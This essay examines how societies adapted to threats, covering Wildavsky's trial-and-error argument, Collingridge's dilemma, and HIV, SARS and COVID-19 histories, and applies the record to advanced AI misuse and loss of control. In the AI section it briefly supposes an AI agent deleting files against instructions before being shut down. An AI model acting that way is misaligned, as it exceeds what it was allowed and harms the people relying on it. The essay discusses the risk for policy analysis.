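# How societies have adapted to technological and biological threats, and what the record says about advanced AI

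## What it means to adapt after a threat appears

Societies have dealt with most new dangers after they appeared, with little help from accurate prediction. Doctors described diseases once patients had them, software companies often repaired flaws after attackers had used them, and legislators wrote factory and traffic rules using accident figures. This history matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments and companies have to decide how much to do about advanced AI systems before those systems cause serious harm, and how far they can rely on reacting afterwards. Some read the record as grounds for confidence. Others answer that past dangers grew slowly enough to study and left survivors able to try again, and that neither may be true of AI.

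### Reacting, anticipating, preparing

Reactive adaptation means changing behaviour, technology or rules to reduce a harm after it has begun to appear. Anticipation means predicting a specific danger and acting to prevent it before harm occurs. In preparedness, which lies between the two, people build the means to respond, such as stockpiles, skills, monitoring and plans, before they know exactly what will happen. Resilience is the ability of a society or system to absorb harm, recover and adapt.

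Road safety illustrates the difference between reactive adaptation, anticipation, preparedness and resilience. A town adapts reactively when it installs a traffic light because three people have died at a junction. Regulators act in anticipation when they limit the weight of a new, very heavy kind of vehicle before anyone sells it, because engineers expect it to crush smaller cars. Ambulance crews, trauma wards and a national crash register are forms of preparedness, since a country can fund them without knowing where the next crash will be. Resilience can be judged after a crash by whether the injured survive, how soon the road reopens, and whether the next year's rules take account of what went wrong.

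Reaction and prevention overlap more than their definitions suggest. Seat belt laws followed decades of deaths, so for the country they were a reaction, but every driver who buckles up is guarding against a crash that has not happened. Much of what people call prevention consists of rules made in response to past harm. Preventing a harm that has no precedent is much rarer, and the argument over AI is mostly about this kind of prevention.

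Road crashes are also unusually easy to learn from. Each harms only a tiny part of the country, one crash does not lead to others, and crashes are common enough for statisticians to tell within a few years whether a rule works. Even so, a century of adapting has not ended the harm. In the early 2000s, motor vehicle accidents killed about 15 of every 100,000 Americans each year, out of about 840 deaths from all causes, according to Aaron and Adam Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety*.

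Preparedness can fail even where the equipment exists. *The Public Management of Risk* (Lodge, 2009) recounts that when a blackout hit London in August 2003, hospitals with emergency generators lost power because nobody had stored the diesel to run them. During the English floods of July 2007, some flood barriers never arrived because the roads to the sites were under water.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

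Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made the fullest case for relying on reaction. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) argues that taking risks makes life safer and that avoiding change is itself dangerous. He used "resilience" to mean both reacting to harm and having the wealth, skills and institutions to react well.

Wildavsky had already made much of the argument in April 1979, days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, he answered the charge that the accident proved too little effort had gone into removing risk. People ordinarily learn by trial and error, trying something and correcting what goes wrong. He thought the critics of nuclear power wanted "trial without error", under which nobody may try a thing until someone can guarantee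 that it will do no harm. The steam engine would have failed that test, as would almost anything new, because people learn many of a new thing's effects only by using it. Fewer trials also mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so existing errors stay uncorrected.

Wildavsky's doubts about prediction start with how much people would need to know. To prevent a harm, Wildavsky and Wildavsky write, people must know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedy would work without making things worse. In the interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, he told Michael Phillips that he had asked a range of people, and searched the literature, for anything important that someone had predicted in his lifetime. He found no examples, not even predictions of the computer revolution, nuclear warfare or feminism. The survey was informal and his conclusion too harsh (H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914),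 but a correct forecast is of limited use if nobody can tell it apart from a hundred wrong ones. There is also too little money to guard against every possible harm. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes a choice between erring by omission, which lets an avoidable disaster happen, and erring by exhaustion, which uses up resources on disasters that never come.

Wildavsky therefore advised accumulating resources that serve many purposes. His example in the Phillips interview was AIDS. As far as he knew, nobody had foreseen anything like it, so nobody could have had a remedy ready, but a lively biotechnology industry could start work on one. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), he argued that safety from accident and disease rose with industrialisation and wealth from 1870 to 1970, except possibly at the highest levels of wealth. In a 1988 review of *Searching for Safety*,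 Katzman accepted this link between wealth and safety on average but doubted it at the margin, noting that relatively poor Utah had a much higher life expectancy than richer Nevada.

Safety measures can create new dangers, because the same thing often does both good and harm. Chlorine in drinking water forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, but untreated water makes people ill in other ways. In *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review for Reason magazine, Walter Olson added that needless precautions that raise air fares put more travellers on the roads, and that blocking nuclear power means burning more coal and wood. Wildavsky also thought that a system whose parts never face risk loses its overall ability to cope with new dangers. He called this the rule of sacrifice. Those parts are sometimes people, and the sociologist James Short (1990) objected in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*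 that a theory about total benefit overlooks fairness to those who suffer from other people's errors.

### The exception for large-scale harm

Wildavsky supported some prevention. *Searching for Safety* allows that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. The 1979 letter recommends guarding against "the most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealing with the rest as they occur. It concedes that relying on resilience alone would overload the capacity to respond.

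These writings seem to contain two separate tests for choosing anticipation over resilience, one about knowledge and the other about the stakes. On Short's reading of the book, anticipation is the better strategy only where people can both predict the change and know what to do about it; if they have only one kind of knowledge, Wildavsky still leaned towards resilience. Wildavsky and Weiner wrote that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

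The tests give the same answer for a well-understood catastrophe but different answers for a danger that might be enormous and that nobody understands well, which is how many people describe advanced AI. The closest case Wildavsky discussed with Phillips was the release of genetically engineered organisms. Critics granted that a disaster was improbable but warned that it could be bad. Wildavsky thought it foolish to give up large benefits, expected within a couple of decades, for that reason. His exception therefore applied only if the danger was probable enough to weigh against the benefits people would give up.

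Short thought the general preference for resilience rested on questionable and possibly dangerous assumptions. Wildavsky had argued that society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just detected, and that governments that monitored public health closely deserve part of the credit for the improvement. If so, the safety gains Wildavsky attributed to trial and error came partly from anticipation and preparedness. Short also worried that the biosphere might be nearing a level of damage from which it could not recover.

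*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse 1988), a book Wildavsky encouraged, is more specific about when trial and error fails. A trial may expose billions of people at once. Its consequences may be irreversible, as when a species dies out. Evidence of harm may come late, as it did for the pesticide DDT, where persuasive proof took about twenty-five years to accumulate. And there may be too many possible sources of harm to watch, as with the more than sixty thousand chemicals then in commercial use in the United States.

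Despite all this, they found no catastrophe in the American record and more sensible regulation than they had expected, though they allowed that luck, or harm that had yet to emerge, might explain some of the good record. Regulators had tried to limit the damage that any error could do. In some cases they had assumed the worst where they were unsure, and had run tests instead of waiting for experience. Such testing is still trial and error, but the errors do less harm. If a chemical poisons laboratory animals, for example, regulators can learn of the danger before anyone sells it.

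### Collingridge's dilemma and the precautionary principle

Trial and error depends on people being able to correct a mistake once they have seen it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason to doubt that they can in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by the blog Technology Liberation Front in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). He argued that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this loss of control to people and institutions adjusting to the technology in the meantime, with some of them acquiring an interest in keeping it.

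Cars fit the pattern, because by the time the death toll was undeniable, suburbs, jobs and tax revenue depended on driving, and a ban was out of the question. Governments could still require seat belts and licences. Collingridge's wording allows for such partial success. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him as calling control of a technology "difficult, and not rarely impossible". The dilemma makes acting early as difficult as reacting late, because early controls rest on guesswork. He favoured technologies and decisions that people can easily reverse later, so that ignorance at the start does less damage.

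Under the version of the precautionary principle that San Francisco made law in 2003, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Lodge describes a stronger version that reverses the burden of proof, prohibiting an activity until someone has shown that it does not cause a particular harm. Wildavsky and Wildavsky objected that the San Francisco version assumes what its supporters ought to prove, that the protective measure does not itself harm health.

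### Advanced AI, misuse and loss of control

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems developers can build, which can write software, carry out research and act through computers with little supervision. The term also covers the more capable systems that may follow, up to and including superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task.

Misuse is harm from people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as a criminal who uses a model to search for software flaws or a group that wants help making a pathogen. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against human intentions and that people can no longer correct.

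The historical record probably bears more directly on misuse of AI than on loss of control. Police, doctors and security engineers have long experience of responding to what human attackers do, even if AI makes those attackers faster and more numerous. But some misuse could do damage that nobody can undo, such as an engineered pandemic. Reactive adaptation assumes that people who notice a harm can then switch off, repair or withdraw whatever is causing it, and loss of control is by definition the situation in which they cannot. Trial and error still works as Wildavsky described for smaller failures that people can stop. For example, if an AI agent deletes files against instructions and its operator shuts it down, the developer can study what happened.

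In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) disputed the idea that poorly understood dangers call for resilience in particular, because people usually know something about them. Venetians during the Black Death had never heard of bacteria, but they knew that something was spreading the disease. Baum wrote that superintelligent AI is less well known than the plague was, and also less suited to an approach based on resilience.

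### Questions to ask of a past case

How much we can learn about AI from a past success depends on the conditions that produced it, so the same facts are worth collecting for each case. One of these facts is what warning people had. The warning might have come from theory, a near miss or a warning shot. A near miss is an event that almost caused a disaster, and people can learn from it without suffering the full loss. A warning shot is a limited disaster that shows a larger one is possible and might prompt action. The English floods of 2007 included a near miss. According to Lodge, the water stopped two centimetres short of flooding an electricity substation whose loss would have meant evacuating up to 1.5 million people.

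Another factor is how fast the harm grew relative to how long the response took. The doubling time, *T*, is how long a growing harm, such as the number of infections, takes to double. The response lag, *L*, is the time from the first harm, which may occur long before anyone notices it, until a response takes effect. A harm that doubles steadily multiplies by 2^(*L*/*T*) during the lag. With a lag of 60 days and a doubling time of 30 days, it grows fourfold. With the same lag and a doubling time of 3 days, it grows about a millionfold, unless there are too few potential victims. This growth depends only on the ratio *L*/*T*, so making the doubling time twice as long helps as much as cutting the lag in half. Some harms build up steadily without doubling, and these grow less sharply as the lag gets longer.

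What people had already prepared also matters, as does whether they prepared it for this danger or another. A response may be quick because people had funded laboratories, passed laws or trained staff years earlier, and a country without these could not count on the same result.

The remaining question is what was lost for good. Every death is a permanent loss, but "irreversible harm" here means harm after which a society cannot return to its earlier state or try again, because such harm stops it from learning by trial and error.

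## HIV: a slow epidemic that spread unseen for decades

The human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) destroys cells that the immune system depends on. After some years, an untreated person can no longer fight off ordinary infections, a condition called AIDS. The virus spreads through sex, through blood and from mother to child. Nobody predicted it, yet someone who starts treatment early today can expect a nearly normal lifespan. That looks like good evidence for reactive adaptation, but HIV has also killed about 44.2 million people, with a plausible range of 33.8 to 61.1 million, according to *Global HIV statistics* (2026) from UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS. Much of that toll came from delays between one step of the response and the next.

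| Step | Date | Years after the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic strain starts spreading in Kinshasa | about 1920 | |
| First US report of AIDS cases | June 1981 | about 60 |
| Identification of the virus | 1983–84 | 2 to 3 |
| US licence for a blood test | March 1985 | 1 |
| US licence for the first drug | March 1987 | 2 |
| Combination therapy | 1996 | 9 |
| Large-scale treatment in poor countries | from 2003 | 7 |

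### Sixty years of hidden spread

HIV accumulates mutations at a fairly steady rate, so virologists can estimate when the epidemic began even though nobody recorded it. The more two samples differ, the longer ago they shared an ancestor. Very old samples make the estimate more reliable, but few exist. One is from blood taken in 1959 in Kinshasa, then the capital of the Belgian Congo. *Direct evidence of extensive diversity of HIV-1 in Kinshasa by 1960* (Worobey et al., 2008) reports another, recovered from a woman's lymph node that doctors in the same city had preserved in paraffin in 1960. The two viruses were already so different that their common ancestor probably dated from near the start of the twentieth century. The woman was 28, and her tissue came from a group of patients whose illnesses doctors could not diagnose, according to the HIV information service i-Base (2008).

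*The early spread and epidemic ignition of HIV-1 in human populations* (Faria et al., 2014) compared viruses from across the Congo basin and traced the pandemic strain, group M, to Kinshasa in about 1920, with a range of 1909 to 1930. The same method, tested on the 1959 sample, dated it to 1958. The virus had passed from chimpanzees to people in southeastern Cameroon, presumably through hunting, and probably reached Kinshasa by river. Railways, which carried more than a million passengers a year by 1948, helped spread it to the southern mining cities.

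For forty years infections grew about 10% a year, roughly as fast as Kinshasa's population, and doubled about every seven years. Around 1960 growth rose to 27% a year, and infections began doubling about every two and a half years. Faria and colleagues suspect that the cause was unsterilised needles at clinics for sexually transmitted diseases, changes in the city's sex trade, or both. If the needles contributed, this is an example of Wildavsky's point that safety measures can create new dangers.

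A related virus, group O, began spreading among people at about the same time and grew almost as fast until 1960. It then stayed mostly in Cameroon and neighboring countries. Someone who knew about both viruses in 1955 would have had little basis for predicting which one would cause a pandemic.

Group M reached Haiti in the mid-1960s, perhaps with Haitian professionals returning from jobs in the Congo. Worobey, Watts and colleagues screened more than 2,000 stored American blood samples from the 1970s and recovered eight viral genomes (*1970s and 'Patient 0' HIV-1 genomes illuminate early HIV/AIDS history*, 2016). They estimate that the virus had reached New York by about 1970, a decade before any doctor reported it.

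The disease itself explains much of the delay. Without treatment, AIDS typically develops about ten years after infection, and for most of that time people feel well and can infect others. When they fall ill, they die of pneumonia, tuberculosis or wasting. These were all common in Kinshasa, so one more such death gave a doctor no reason to suspect a new virus.

The epidemic went unnoticed partly because of who fell ill. Most early patients in central Africa had little access to hospitals with advanced laboratories. In New York, pneumonia deaths among people who injected heroin rose in the late 1970s, but health officials recognised the rise as part of the AIDS epidemic only years later.

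### The five cases in Los Angeles

The first published report, the US Centers for Disease Control's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981), described five young gay men in Los Angeles. They had a lung infection that in the United States almost always occurred in people with severely weakened immune systems. The men did not know one another, and two had already died.

James Curran, who coordinated the CDC's first AIDS task force, explained in a note added in 1996 why the agency's scientists quickly saw the importance of these cases. Pentamidine, a drug for this pneumonia, had no US licence, and doctors could get it only from the CDC. Staff had already noticed requests for similar patients in New York. The CDC had set up the service to supply a rare drug, but it also helped the agency detect a new disease. Kinshasa had nothing comparable. By the end of 1981 the CDC knew of 270 cases and 121 deaths,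 according to the Georgia Department of Public Health.

The 1981 report suggested that cytomegalovirus, a common virus found in all five men, might be involved. That turned out to be wrong, but by the end of 1982 the pattern of cases pointed strongly to something that spread through sex and blood. Early in 1983, 21 months after the first report, the US Public Health Service advised against sex with anyone known or suspected to have AIDS and asked people at high risk not to donate blood. Nobody had yet published work identifying the virus. Like the Venetians in Baum's plague example, officials could act on how the disease spread before they knew what caused it.

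Political attention came later. President Reagan gave no major speech on AIDS until May 1987, by which time more than 20,000 Americans had died.

### Research done for other reasons

A French team reported isolating the virus in 1983, and an American team published stronger evidence that it caused AIDS in 1984. They could work so quickly because of earlier research on cancer. HIV is a retrovirus, meaning it carries its genes as RNA, copies them into DNA with an enzyme called reverse transcriptase, and inserts the DNA into the chromosomes of the cell it infects. Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently discovered the enzyme in 1970 while studying viruses that cause tumours in animals. In 1976 Robert Gallo's laboratory at the US National Cancer Institute, which was looking for human cancer viruses, found a way to keep human T cells growing in culture, and in 1980 it reported the first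 known human retrovirus. The French team grew cells from a patient's lymph node and recognised a retrovirus by its reverse transcriptase activity.

Once laboratories could grow HIV in quantity, companies could make a blood test. Before 1985, blood banks could do little more than turn away donors who seemed at risk. Roughly half of Americans with haemophilia caught HIV, because their treatment used clotting factor pooled from thousands of donors. By 1996, Curran wrote, screening and the exclusion of high-risk donors had virtually eliminated this route of infection in the United States.

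The chemist Jerome Horwitz made the first HIV drug, zidovudine (also called AZT), in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment, but it failed against cancer. Zidovudine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA, and when reverse transcriptase uses it in place of that building block, the new DNA strand stops growing. In a trial of 282 seriously ill patients, 19 people on placebo died, compared with one on zidovudine.

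If doctors had discovered AIDS in 1961, scientists would not yet have known about reverse transcriptase, so they could not have measured or blocked it. Doctors could still have advised people about sex and needles, and in Kinshasa that might have prevented more deaths than any later drug. But the quick laboratory response of the 1980s depended on two decades of research that was not aimed at HIV. This supports Wildavsky's case for general capacity, though he credited the biotechnology industry, and much of this work was publicly funded cancer research.

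General capacity has not solved every problem HIV poses. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but more than forty years later no regulator has licensed one.

### Why one drug failed and three worked

Zidovudine prolonged lives, but its benefit usually faded because the virus became resistant. Reverse transcriptase makes frequent copying errors. Any particular one-letter change in the virus's genes appears in about one new copy in 100,000. In an untreated patient the virus may infect about 100 million new cells a day, so about a thousand of them receive a virus with that change. If the patient then starts a drug that the change protects against, those viruses multiply while the drug holds back the others. By 1989 virologists had isolated resistant virus from patients who had taken zidovudine for six months or more.

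To resist several drugs taken together, a copy of the virus needs several mutations. If each drug requires one mutation and the mutations arise independently, about one copy in 10 billion resists two drugs, and such a copy appears once every hundred days in this patient. For three drugs, it is one copy in a million billion, or one every ten million days. This calculation is simplified, since some drugs take several mutations to defeat and some mutations defeat several drugs. But three drugs also stop nearly all copying, which leaves few chances to mutate. Doctors who added new drugs one at a time in the early 1990s lost much of this advantage, because the virus could become resistant to each in turn.

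By 1996 doctors had enough suitable drugs to combine them in treatment. These included protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme that HIV needs to make working virus particles. Companies had developed them partly by drawing on research into a similar enzyme involved in blood pressure. The US death rate from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. Combination therapy also prevents sexual transmission when it keeps the virus at undetectable levels. It does not cure HIV, because viral DNA survives in resting cells, and the virus usually returns within weeks if treatment stops.

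### A treatment that most patients could not get

In 2000 the combination typically cost more than $10,000 per person per year, and most people with HIV lived in African countries that could not afford anything near that price. Worldwide deaths kept rising until 2004, when they peaked at 2.1 million, eight years after doctors first had a treatment that could have prevented most of them.

In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic drug combination for about $350 a year, while activists fought drug companies over patents. Donors set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and in 2003 President George W. Bush announced PEPFAR, the US programme that became the largest funder of HIV treatment abroad. According to UNAIDS, 7.6 million people were on treatment in 2010 and 32.1 million in 2025. Deaths fell to 570,000 in 2025, and new infections fell to 1.2 million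 from a peak of 3.5 million in 1994.

The US government credits PEPFAR with saving about 25 million lives. The estimate depends on modelling what would have happened without the programme, so it is much less certain than a count of patients. A very large effect is still plausible, since most people with untreated HIV eventually die of it.

The UNAIDS figures also allow a rough estimate of the death toll from the delay in access. Drawing straight lines between its estimates of annual deaths for 2004, 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025 gives between 24 and 25 million deaths from 2004 onwards, more than half of the total. Most people who have died of AIDS therefore died at least eight years after scientists had developed effective treatment. No programme could have saved all of them, because many never had a diagnosis and many countries lacked clinics and staff.

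Adaptation therefore succeeded medically, and HIV did not irreversibly harm whole societies. Even countries where life expectancy fell by more than a decade could rebuild their health services and recover much of the loss. They had time because HIV spreads slowly. A respiratory virus whose cases double in days would not have left time for fifteen years of drug research, or for the seven more years before treatment reached the poor.

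### Lenacapavir and the aid cuts

The newest preventive drug has moved from rich countries to poor ones faster than combination therapy did. Lenacapavir disrupts the protein shell around the virus's genes, and one injection lasts six months. Its manufacturer, Gilead, tested it in two large trials. One of them, PURPOSE 1, randomly assigned 5,338 young women and adolescent girls in South Africa and Uganda to the injection or to one of two daily pills. None of the 2,134 on lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with 39 of 2,136 on the newer pill and 16 of 1,068 on the older one. Neither pill reduced infections significantly below the rate expected without any preventive drug, mainly because few participants took the pills regularly, a problem that a twice-yearly injection avoids.

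The PURPOSE 2 trial, run in seven countries, enrolled men, transgender people and non-binary people who have sex with men. Two of the 2,179 people on lenacapavir caught HIV, as did nine of the 1,086 on the older daily pill. The infection rate on lenacapavir was 96% below the rate expected without preventive drugs.

US regulators approved the injection for prevention in June 2025, at a list price of more than $28,000 a year. Generic versions should reach eligible lower-income countries in 2027 at $40 a year, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). By October 2026, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received the injection, less than 1% of the 20 million people who UNAIDS estimates need some form of preventive HIV drug. UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) reports that Gilead has not granted Brazil a licence for generics, although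 Brazil hosted part of the trials.

The United States and other donors abruptly cut aid in 2025, and international HIV funding fell from $8.8 billion to $7.3 billion in a year. Clinics closed without warning, according to The Express Tribune's *UN calls HIV funding cuts ‘most significant setback in decades’* (2025). Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026) reports that, in the countries that provided figures, about 446,000 fewer people received preventive drugs in 2025 than in 2024. In Zimbabwe, services for sex workers collapsed entirely, according to Global Issues' *HIV prevention and treatment services faltering, warns UNAIDS* (2026).

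The worldwide totals do not yet show a reversal. The number of people on treatment rose by a million in 2025, and estimated deaths and new infections both fell slightly, though infections rose in 21 countries. But the long delay between infection and illness, which hid the virus in Kinshasa, also hides the effects of a budget cut. Someone who catches HIV in 2026 because they couldn't get a preventive drug may not fall ill until the mid-2030s. Health services are also testing less for advanced HIV disease, with tests down 35% across six countries between 2024 and 2025.

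## SARS and COVID-19: two similar viruses with opposite outcomes

Two closely related coronaviruses cause severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and COVID-19. They share about four-fifths of their genetic sequence and enter human cells by attaching to the same protein. SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, reached about thirty countries and infected some 8,100 people, of whom nearly 800 died. By July 2003 health workers had stopped it without a vaccine or an effective drug. COVID-19 appeared in central China in late 2019. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates from deaths above the number expected in a normal year that COVID-19 had killed about 18 million people outside China by December 2021.

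Scientists sequenced the COVID-19 virus faster than the SARS virus. They had the SARS sequence by April 2003, five months after the first known case, and published the COVID-19 sequence in January 2020, about six weeks after the first known cases. Yet health workers stopped only SARS, largely because people who caught it fell ill before they became very infectious.

### Why isolation stopped SARS

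In February 2003 a sick doctor from Guangdong province stayed in a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who carried the SARS virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert in March. Hospitals isolated patients, and health workers traced and quarantined their contacts.

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when such measures succeed. Their model uses two main numbers. The basic reproduction number, *R*₀, is how many people one infected person infects on average when nobody is immune or taking precautions. The other, *θ* (theta), is the share of those infections that happen before the person spreading the disease has symptoms, including all infections from people who never develop any.

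If health workers isolate every patient the moment symptoms begin, each patient infects an average of *R*₀ × *θ* people, all before isolation. The outbreak shrinks if this product is below 1, or equivalently if *θ* is below 1/*R*₀.

For SARS, Fraser and colleagues estimated an *R*₀ of 2 to 4 and a *θ* below 0.11. If *R*₀ is 3 and *θ* is 0.1, their product is 0.3, so a hundred patients infect thirty people, who infect nine. For the original strain of COVID-19, typical early estimates were an *R*₀ of about 2.5 and a *θ* of about 0.45. The product is about 1.1, so the outbreak keeps growing even with perfect isolation.

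Real isolation misses people. If health workers isolate only a fraction *ε* of patients when symptoms begin, each case infects *R*₀ × (1 − *ε* + *εθ*) others. With the same values, the formula gives these results:

| Share of patients isolated | SARS: infections per case | COVID-19: infections per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 1.13 |

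SARS could be contained even when isolation was incomplete or late. Isolating three in four patients was just enough to control it at an *R*₀ of 3, though not at 4. *θ* also rises with any delay between symptoms and isolation, but SARS patients carried the most virus five to ten days after they fell ill. Isolation could therefore still work in Hong Kong, where many took two days or more to reach hospital. SARS also made people sick enough to go to hospital, where doctors could recognise it, while many people with COVID-19 had only a cough or no symptoms.

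The result for COVID-19 is close enough to 1 that different estimates could put it on either side. If *θ* was 0.35, perfect isolation would have worked in theory, though isolating 90% of patients would still have narrowly failed. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* points out that perfect isolation is impossible, so some outbreaks with a *θ* below 1/*R*₀ will also escape control. The SARS result is also somewhat uncertain. In *Model Parameters and Outbreak Control for SARS*, a quarter of the plausible values for infections per case stayed above 1 even with perfect isolation, so contact tracing and other precautions may have been necessary.

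Isolation was still worth doing against COVID-19. People typically passed on the virus about five days after catching it. With that interval, by Fraser and colleagues' approximation, cutting infections per case from 2.5 to 1.13 lengthens the outbreak's doubling time from two or three days to about four weeks. But stopping the outbreak required measures that also applied to people who felt well, such as masks, quarantine for contacts and limits on gatherings.

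Contact tracing can reach people before they fall ill. In Fraser and colleagues' best case, where tracers find every contact at once, it cuts transmission by up to a further factor of four. Early models of COVID-19 gave less encouraging results. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a model in which, for an *R*₀ above 2.5, tracing and isolation stopped the outbreak only when less than 1% of transmission occurred before symptoms. The review also covers models in which airport screening caught only 34% to 54% of infected travellers.

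If a threat spreads mostly before anyone can recognise it, a response that waits for visible harm will fail, however prompt it is. HIV is the extreme case, and Fraser and colleagues put its *θ* above 80%. They also recommended measuring *θ* early in any new outbreak by tracing who infected whom among the first few hundred patients. But in February 2020, US rules largely limited tests to people with symptoms who had travelled to China or met a known patient, so testing could reveal little about infections without symptoms.

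### The cost of waiting one week

The United States confirmed its first imported case on 20 January 2020, and most of the country began distancing in mid-March. Epidemiologists at Columbia University estimated how many deaths an earlier start would have prevented. They modelled the spread of the virus within and between 3,142 counties, using data on commuting and other travel, and fitted the model to daily reported cases and deaths from 21 February to 3 May. This let them estimate how fast the virus was spreading in each place over time. They then shifted the transmission rates from 15 March onwards one or two weeks earlier and reran the model.

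The version released in May 2020 estimated that acting one week earlier would have prevented about 35,000 deaths (range 28,000 to 42,000) by 3 May, or 54% of the total. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89%. In the New York metropolitan area, where the virus was already spreading widely, acting one week earlier would have prevented 86% of deaths.

These figures assume that people would have stayed at home just as readily in early March, when few of them knew anyone who was ill. The Columbia team acknowledged that early action is harder than it looks in a simulation because of uncertainty, economic worries and slow public compliance. Johns Hopkins' review of the work, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, points out that the results apply mainly to dense metropolitan areas and that the model lumps all the measures together. The model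 therefore cannot show whether closing schools or banning concerts mattered more. It also stops on 3 May, and some of the people it counts as saved might have caught the virus later in 2020.

*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* estimates that locking down England a week earlier would have cut deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600, and that waiting another week would have raised them to 132,800. An earlier lockdown could also have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn restrictions. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* finds that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths in England by 1 June, roughly 50% more than the first estimate. It also finds that full lockdown could have lasted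 35 days instead of 69, because there would have been fewer infections to bring down.

### A vaccine in eleven months

Until 2020 the fastest vaccine on record, against mumps, had taken about four years. The first COVID-19 vaccines took less than one.

| Date | Step | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle on a vaccine design | 2 |
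| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | Large final trials of the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines begin | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | 303 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December | First dose outside a trial | 332 |
| 11 December | The United States authorises the same vaccine | 335 |

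Designing the vaccine took two days, and testing it took most of the remaining time. Companies saved time by overlapping stages of testing that they normally run one after another, and governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A vaccine trial also has to wait until enough participants catch the disease, and the epidemic was so large in the autumn of 2020 that this happened quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had 170 cases by its final analysis, 162 of them among people who had received a placebo.

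Designing a vaccine in two days was possible because the research it relied on was already finished. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries temporary instructions for making a protein. A person's cells follow these instructions to make one protein from the virus, and the immune system learns to recognise it. For a new virus, the manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps almost everything else. Cells react to foreign RNA as if it were an infection, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of its building blocks greatly weakens this reaction. Other researchers spent years developing the tiny fat droplets that carry RNA into cells, and the first drug to use such droplets reached patients in 2018.

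The choice of protein drew on work on the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Scientists identified MERS in 2012, and it has killed about a third of its known patients. Coronaviruses enter cells with a spike protein that changes shape as it fuses with the cell. The most useful antibodies recognise the shape it has before fusion, but a spike made on its own tends to spring into the later shape. In 2017 American researchers working on MERS reported holding the spike in its earlier shape by replacing two of its building blocks with proline, which is stiffer. The same change worked on the new virus's spike, and both companies used it.

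So the vaccine owed much of its speed to preparedness, even though it looks like the great success of reactive adaptation in 2020. The MERS work was more targeted than the general capacity that Wildavsky recommended and that had helped against HIV. Nobody had predicted COVID-19, but the researchers had chosen a family of viruses that had already caused two dangerous outbreaks. Others struggled to continue such work once the danger seemed to have passed. A group in Texas had manufactured a SARS vaccine by 2016 but could not find the money to test it in people.

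The virus's biology also made a vaccine easier to design. The immune system usually clears a coronavirus without help, so a vaccine only has to imitate the natural response. The immune system almost never clears HIV, which still has no vaccine.

Poor countries again had to wait, this time for vaccines, though not as long as they had waited for HIV treatment. Watson and colleagues report that by 8 December 2021, 55.9% of people worldwide had received at least one dose, but fewer than 4% of people in low-income countries had received a full course. COVAX, the international programme for sharing vaccines, had aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in the countries it supplied. If low-income countries had reached that level, vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths there. That is roughly 80,000 deaths, a fairly small number mainly because these countries have young populations and COVID-19 mostly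 killed the old.

### Two estimates of lives saved

Estimates of how many deaths the vaccines prevented differ by a factor of eight. *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower number than Watson and colleagues did, although it covers a period almost four times as long.

| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
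| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | Start of vaccination to October 2024 |
| Deaths prevented | 19.8 million | 2.5 million |
| Alternative assumptions | 14.4 million, using only officially reported COVID-19 deaths | 1.4 to 4.0 million |
| Doses per death prevented | About 280 | About 5,400 |

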